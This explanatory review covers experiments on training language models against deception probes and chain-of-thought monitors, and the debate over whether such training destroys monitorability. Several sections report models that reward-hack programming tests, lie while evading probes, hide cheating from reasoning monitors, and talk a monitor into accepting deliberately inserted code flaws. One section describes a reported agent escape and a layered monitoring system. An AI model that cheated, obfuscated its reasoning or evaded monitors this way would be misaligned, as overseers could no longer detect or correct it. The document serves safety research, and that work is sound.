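Wong and colleagues also found direct evidence that training is less likely to end in cheating when honest success is easier. On their hardest set of programming problems, every run without a monitor ended in cheating. When they replaced some problems with easier ones, the share fell to 60%. Honest attempts earned rewards more often on the easier set, so the loophole offered less of an advantage.

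Prasad and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their setting, it was easier for the policy to learn the behaviour they wanted than to earn high scores without it. They add that this could change with further training. Their main run lasted 360 steps, and the share of errors that the policy corrected was still rising at the end, so the experiment doesn't show where a much longer run would lead.

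### Whether detection survives training

Some researchers oppose training on probe scores because developers might lose a way to check the finished model. Experiments so far have had mixed results. Cundy and Gleave found that almost all answers from the GRPO policy that lied in 93% of its answers scored below the detector's original threshold. But many scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes selected good passages about equally well from the trained policy's activations and from the frozen copy's, although they tested this with only one training run.

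Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured the effect on detection directly. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to give fewer toxic replies to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they also had a text classifier pick the replies. They then tested probes kept out of training and new probes fitted to the trained model.

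| Who picked the replies | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes kept out of training | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three versions improved on it. Unexpectedly, toxicity remained easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the internal feature because the model has to use it to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones.

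They also tried adding the probe's score to an ordinary fine-tuning loss:

total loss = loss on the text + λ × the probe's probability of toxicity.

Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the second term, a penalty, and to 35% with it. The penalty barely worked, since the difference was three replies in a test of 100. New probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.957, but detectability after training doesn't show that a penalty worked.

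These results come from one run per method on a very small model. Toxicity is also visible in the text, whereas a lie may look exactly like an honest answer. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic features inside the model or only kept them out of its replies.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) extends the method to dishonesty. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, using probes trained on examples of a model following instructions to deceive. If z is a probe's score for a token, with positive scores meaning dishonesty, the loss for that token is

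max(0, 1 + z).

The loss was zero once the score was −1 or lower. A KL penalty kept the model close to its original answers on ordinary requests. No other part of the loss rewarded deception, so the incentives were closer to those in Prasad and colleagues' setup than to those in Cundy and Gleave's.

The main finding is that it matters whether the probes are updated during training. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, the loss from frozen probes fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probes after each change to the model, harmful answers became much less common. The frozen probes had become outdated because the model's activations changed during training. Prasad and colleagues succeeded with frozen probes, but they also froze the model that the probes read, so its activations stayed the same.

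The researchers measured honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict beliefs it has stated. The original model scored 0.47. Training with one updated linear probe raised the score to 0.63, and training with several together raised it to 0.75 without a loss of general ability. Both improved scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its score on the same benchmark. The answers stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise in the prompt. But on harmful requests, many answers turned into garbled text, because a low probe score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

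New linear probes fitted to the trained honesty models had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as probes on the original model. This shows the models still represented the difference between honest and dishonest examples from the labelled dataset. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch the lies the trained models still told. The updated probes have a similar limitation. Each update used the same labelled examples, so the probes could follow changes in how the model represented those examples, but they had no labels for any new kind of lie.

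## Deciding how to use an imperfect truth signal

A developer can use a truth signal to test a finished model, monitor it in deployment, filter training data, help labellers, or reward the model. Uses later in this list put more pressure on the signal, meaning that they more strongly favour dishonest answers it misses. This pressure can make a model more honest, but it also makes a good score harder to trust.

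### Testing a finished model

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) retells an example by Matt MacDermott. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) A developer has a list of training methods, 90% of which produce misaligned models, whose aims differ from hers. She also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If she tries 100 methods, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test.

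Suppose she instead adds a penalty to the training loss for failing the test, and the test is easy to fool. Nearly every model then passes, so she learns nothing from a pass, and the chance stays at about 10%.

The developer may release a bad model if it passes the test, and she has to train again if a good one fails. Only 18 models in 100 pass in this example, so she would need between five and six attempts on average, which few developers could afford with their largest models. Returning to a saved copy from earlier in training would cost less. But if she keeps adjusting her method until the model passes, she is optimising against the test by hand, and a pass gradually becomes weaker evidence that the model is good.

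### Monitoring a model in use

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 100 is dishonest, and the detector flags 90% of dishonest answers and 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, it would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 dishonest ones and 9,900 of the 990,000 honest ones, so only 48% of its alarms would be right.

| Dishonest answers | True alarms per million answers | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Lies missed |
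|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |

Real detectors may do worse. Obeso and colleagues built a linear probe for long factual answers that caught 65% of false items and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. If one item in 100 were false, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a second check, but much more if it blocks an honest answer. OpenAI therefore starts with detectors that need little compute and uses more demanding ones later. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company described four layers on 29 October 2026. Activation probes flag activity first, and they are tuned to catch as much as possible even though this causes false alarms. A language model then reviews the flagged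 activity, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. The probes look for misbehaviour in general, not specifically for lies.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the company is still testing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. In the example with one lie in 100, the detector leaves 981,100 answers unflagged, including 1,000 lies. A 5% sample would contain about 49,000 answers and 50 of those lies. If the reviewer recognises them, the developer can multiply their number by 20 to estimate how many lies the detector misses. She could not estimate this from the alarms alone, but the sample requires more than twice as many reviews as the alarms do.

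An earlier version of the monitoring system added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Diario TI reports that when OpenAI reconstructed the July attack on Hugging Face, the current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. No independent body has published a check of that result.

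Monitoring a model with a truth signal does not weaken the signal as long as the alarms don't influence training. But a developer who retrains the model whenever alarms rise, and stops when they fall, is using the monitor as a slow training signal.

### Filtering training data

A developer can also delete flagged answers before training on the rest. With the same mix as before (90 honest answers, 9 caught lies and 1 missed lie), filtering leaves 91 answers with 1 lie, so the share of lies falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the remaining lies are the ones the detector missed, so running it again on the filtered data would make the data look clean even though they aren't.

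Filtering a fixed dataset once puts only slight pressure on the signal, since it raises the share of missed lies from 1% to 1.1%. False alarms remove honest answers, which matters most if the false alarms are concentrated in one subject, because the model then learns less about that subject.

The pressure grows if the developer filters a model's own answers during reinforcement learning. Each round removes the lies that the detector catches, while the lies it misses are still rewarded and become more common. Filtering may also leave hidden traces of bad behaviour in the remaining answers. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat on its tasks. They removed the cheating answers and trained a second model on the rest, but it still learned to cheat.

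### Helping labellers

When a detector decides which answers get careful review, each lie it misses goes to labellers who may reward it. A false alarm costs an unnecessary review. Random checks can reduce the danger. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a lie earned an average reward of 2 − 3d, where d is the chance of catching it, and a true answer earned 1. If the developer also sends a share c of unflagged answers to expert labellers, who always recognise lies, the chance of catching a lie becomes

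d + (1 − d)c.

For a type of lie that the detector catches only 10% of the time, lying earns less than honesty once c is above about 26%. If the detector never catches it, c has to be above one third. In their cost example of 120,000 answers, checking a third of the unflagged ones would require about 35,000 expert labels on top of the original 18,000. The extra labels would cancel much of the saving, but honesty would earn more than lying even if the policy learned to evade the detector completely, and the checks would reveal the evasion.

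A labeller can use an alarm to find out what went wrong as well as to lower an answer's score. If a model cheated because a test was faulty, the developer can repair the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a judge model describe the misbehaviour, deriving a general principle from the description, and training the model to follow that principle. The essay predicts that this will teach less concealment than penalising each detected case, but it reports no experiment comparing the two.

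### Rewarding the model

The signal needs to be most accurate when it is used as a reward, because training reinforces the lies it misses and teaches the model to avoid true statements it wrongly flags. After training, a good score no longer shows whether the model has become honest or has learned to evade the signal.

The amount of pressure depends on how the developer uses the score. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked with Wong on the programming experiments, distinguishes two methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss and use calculus to find which changes in the weights would improve the score. Some of those changes may alter the activations that the probe reads without making the answer more honest. The developer can instead use the score in reinforcement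 learning as a reward for a finished answer, which gives training no direct information about how to change the activations.

Nanda is less worried about the second method, but says it could still break the probe. A commenter on his essay expects it to be worse than the first, because reinforcement learning might teach a model to evade many probes at once, while the first method might defeat only the probe in use. Nanda lists the difference between the two methods as an open question.

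### The dispute over training on internals

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the strictest position, that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the process that produced it or the techniques used to study that process. Training on those techniques would teach the model to defeat them, and developers would be unable to see its thinking when they most needed to. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the reason in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

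This argument holds even if training on a probe usually produces an honest model, because a developer who has used her best detectors for training cannot tell whether her own model is honest.

Nanda replies that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers already train on judgments of a model's answers, which also reward lies that look good. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this but forbid training on a model's internals, and thinks only experiments can show whether training on internals is different. Some properties may be easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. A commenter adds that many reward models are little more than a probe on a network's final layer, and developers have used them without obviously ruining interpretability.

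Critics can avoid the inconsistency Nanda complains of by also objecting to training on human approval of answers. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the researcher John Wentworth does object to it, because he thinks it hides the problems that remain. But his position rules out most of the methods that developers now use to make models helpful and honest.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about straightforward training of language models, but defends research on a different design. A person can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so he thinks the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. It updates beliefs by checking predictions, and reward directly changes only desires. Basing reward on beliefs therefore creates no direct pressure to disguise them.

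Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy of Gemma provided a similar separation, since training could not change the network that the probes read. Byrnes later added that even with such a separation, the reward reinforces any deception that the system happens to try and the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave's policies learned such deceptions even though their detector was also frozen. Language models also have no known division between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggests using the reward to update only the weights responsible for desires, but notes that such weights may not exist.

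### Whether honesty is the easiest way to score well

Much of the disagreement is about how training responds to a penalty. Nanda expects it to find the easiest solution. The probe therefore has to be extremely robust if the model can succeed at its task only by defeating it, but if the model can also succeed honestly, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than honesty is to learn. On this view, a weak probe could be enough to discourage a bad habit that gains the model little, while a much better one might fail against a lie that is essential to a high reward.

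Early evidence for the strict position came from OpenAI, which reported in March 2025 that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought was very good at spotting attempts to cheat on programming tests. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. But *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports Josh Levy's objection that the monitor read only the model's reasoning during this training, not its actions, so the model could avoid the penalty just by not mentioning the cheating. A monitor that also read the code might have made honest work the easier option.

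The essay also describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when a monitor saw only the code. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model learned to persuade it that the flaws were harmless. When the model had to get past both monitors, it could not use its reasoning to insert more flaws without alerting the monitor that saw the reasoning. This supports using several different signals, though a more capable model might still get past both monitors.

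In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which the same essay summarises, researchers penalised models that triggered deception probes while learning to cheat on programming tasks. Some models' activations changed so that the probes no longer responded, and other models wrote justifications for cheating that did not trigger the probes. With a large enough probe penalty and KL penalty, the models became honest. To predict when training will make chains of thought harder to monitor, Kaufmann and colleagues classify the reward for reasoning as aligned with, unrelated to, or in conflict with the reward for the answer. In their experiments, only conflicting rewards had this effect.

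Together, these results count against an absolute ban, but they do not help much with the hardest cases. A developer can recognise a conflict in a programming exercise because she knows how to cheat on it, but she may miss one when human judges systematically reward a falsehood that she also believes.

### Whether a held-out measure stays independent

A held-out measure is a test of honesty that plays no part in training. It is useful only if its mistakes differ from those of the training signal. In MacDermott's example, a model that passes one test has a 50% chance of being aligned. Passing a second, equally accurate test raises that chance to 90% if the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, but leaves it at 50% if their mistakes are exactly the same.

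The same calculation applies after training on the first test. If models have learned to fool that test, passing the second still raises the chance from 10% to 50%, provided that learning to fool the first did not also teach them to fool the second.

Bronson Schoen argues in a comment on Nanda's essay that training on internals threatens this independence more than training on answers does. A developer who trains on answers can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If she trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the behaviour may have moved somewhere she has no tool to examine. He also worries that companies will assume a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise.

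Nanda responds that a model's internals can be measured in many ways. If simple weighted-sum probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and training on one concept may leave probes for another intact. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough to serve as a final test, since he does not yet trust any lie detector. Cooney and colleagues' results support that doubt. If a probe is already a poor test, a developer gives up less by training on it, but it is also a poor reward.

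Nanda expects that regularly retraining the probe would make training more effective but damage later probes, because the model would be under continual pressure to become unreadable. If the probe is frozen, he thinks a developer could probably fit a new one afterwards. In the honesty experiment on Qwen3-14B, however, new probes still separated the labelled examples almost perfectly after training with updated probes. This result reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because it comes from one model and one set of examples.

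Training can affect a measure even when the measure is not part of the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only on answers can make reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because the answer depends on the reasoning, training may reinforce safe-looking reasoning that makes a rewarded answer more likely. The paper proposes two ways to reduce these effects.

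A more capable model may also have more control over what a held-out measure can detect. In tests on medium-length reasoning, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

### What laboratories do

Companies have made clearer commitments about chains of thought than about probes. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September 2026 say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and publish tests of how well monitors can read them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures how well monitors can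 read its models' chains of thought, both during training and before deployment.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless exposed chains of thought to graders by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic did so in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on chains of thought, but warns that similar mistakes could invalidate evidence that developers later use to make safety decisions.

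Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random grader inputs. If 8% of all inputs contain the reasoning, the sample has a 99.98% chance of including at least one that does. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. For rarer errors, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a record, then checking automatically whether the reward changes.

OpenAI found the errors with an automated scan of past training runs and concluded that they had probably done little harm, because the graders' rewards were not measurably different and the models' reasoning remained about as easy to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but describes a harm these checks could miss. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of those, and the grader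 marked it down only then. The penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million, too few to change the averages, but training might still teach the model to stop mentioning it. The reviewer estimates a perhaps 3% chance that the training suppressed warning signs like this.

No large developer appears to have announced that it trains a released model on a truth probe. Nanda would be very surprised if one did this kind of training soon, because adding probes to a leading laboratory's training system would be difficult, but a commenter thinks it would take a few days. Some critics fear that Goodfire, an interpretability company, will sell such methods to leading laboratories, though Nanda does not believe this is its main plan.

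### Questions to answer before choosing a use

The experiments so far suggest six questions for a developer to answer before she lets a truth signal influence training:

1. What does a missed lie earn? It earned the most in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, where some policies lied almost all the time, and nothing in Prasad and colleagues', where hallucinations fell. If lies that escape detection earn the most, the developer should change the reward before adding a detector to it.
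2. Can the model score well honestly? Making abstention cheaper than a wrong answer reduced false answers in the TruthRL experiments. If honesty requires knowledge that the model lacks, the reward has to leave room for "I don't know".
3. Do the signal's mistakes follow a pattern? Random errors did little harm in Wong and colleagues' experiments, but a policy can learn whatever the missed lies have in common, so the developer should examine them.
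4. Does the signal work on this model's own lies, at a threshold chosen beforehand? Cooney and colleagues' probe on the answer did hardly better than guessing on trained lies at its threshold. A developer with a signal like that should not use it as a reward, and should expect little from its alarms.
5. Does it still work when the truth differs from what people believe? Levinstein and Herrmann's labelled statements could not separate the two. If the developer has no questions that do, she may be training an evaluation simulator.
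6. What will remain to check the result? Without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even Zhou's panel of three different judges accepted more wrong answers after training. The developer therefore needs correct answers that stay out of training, and a detector that she has shown to make different mistakes from the one she trains on.
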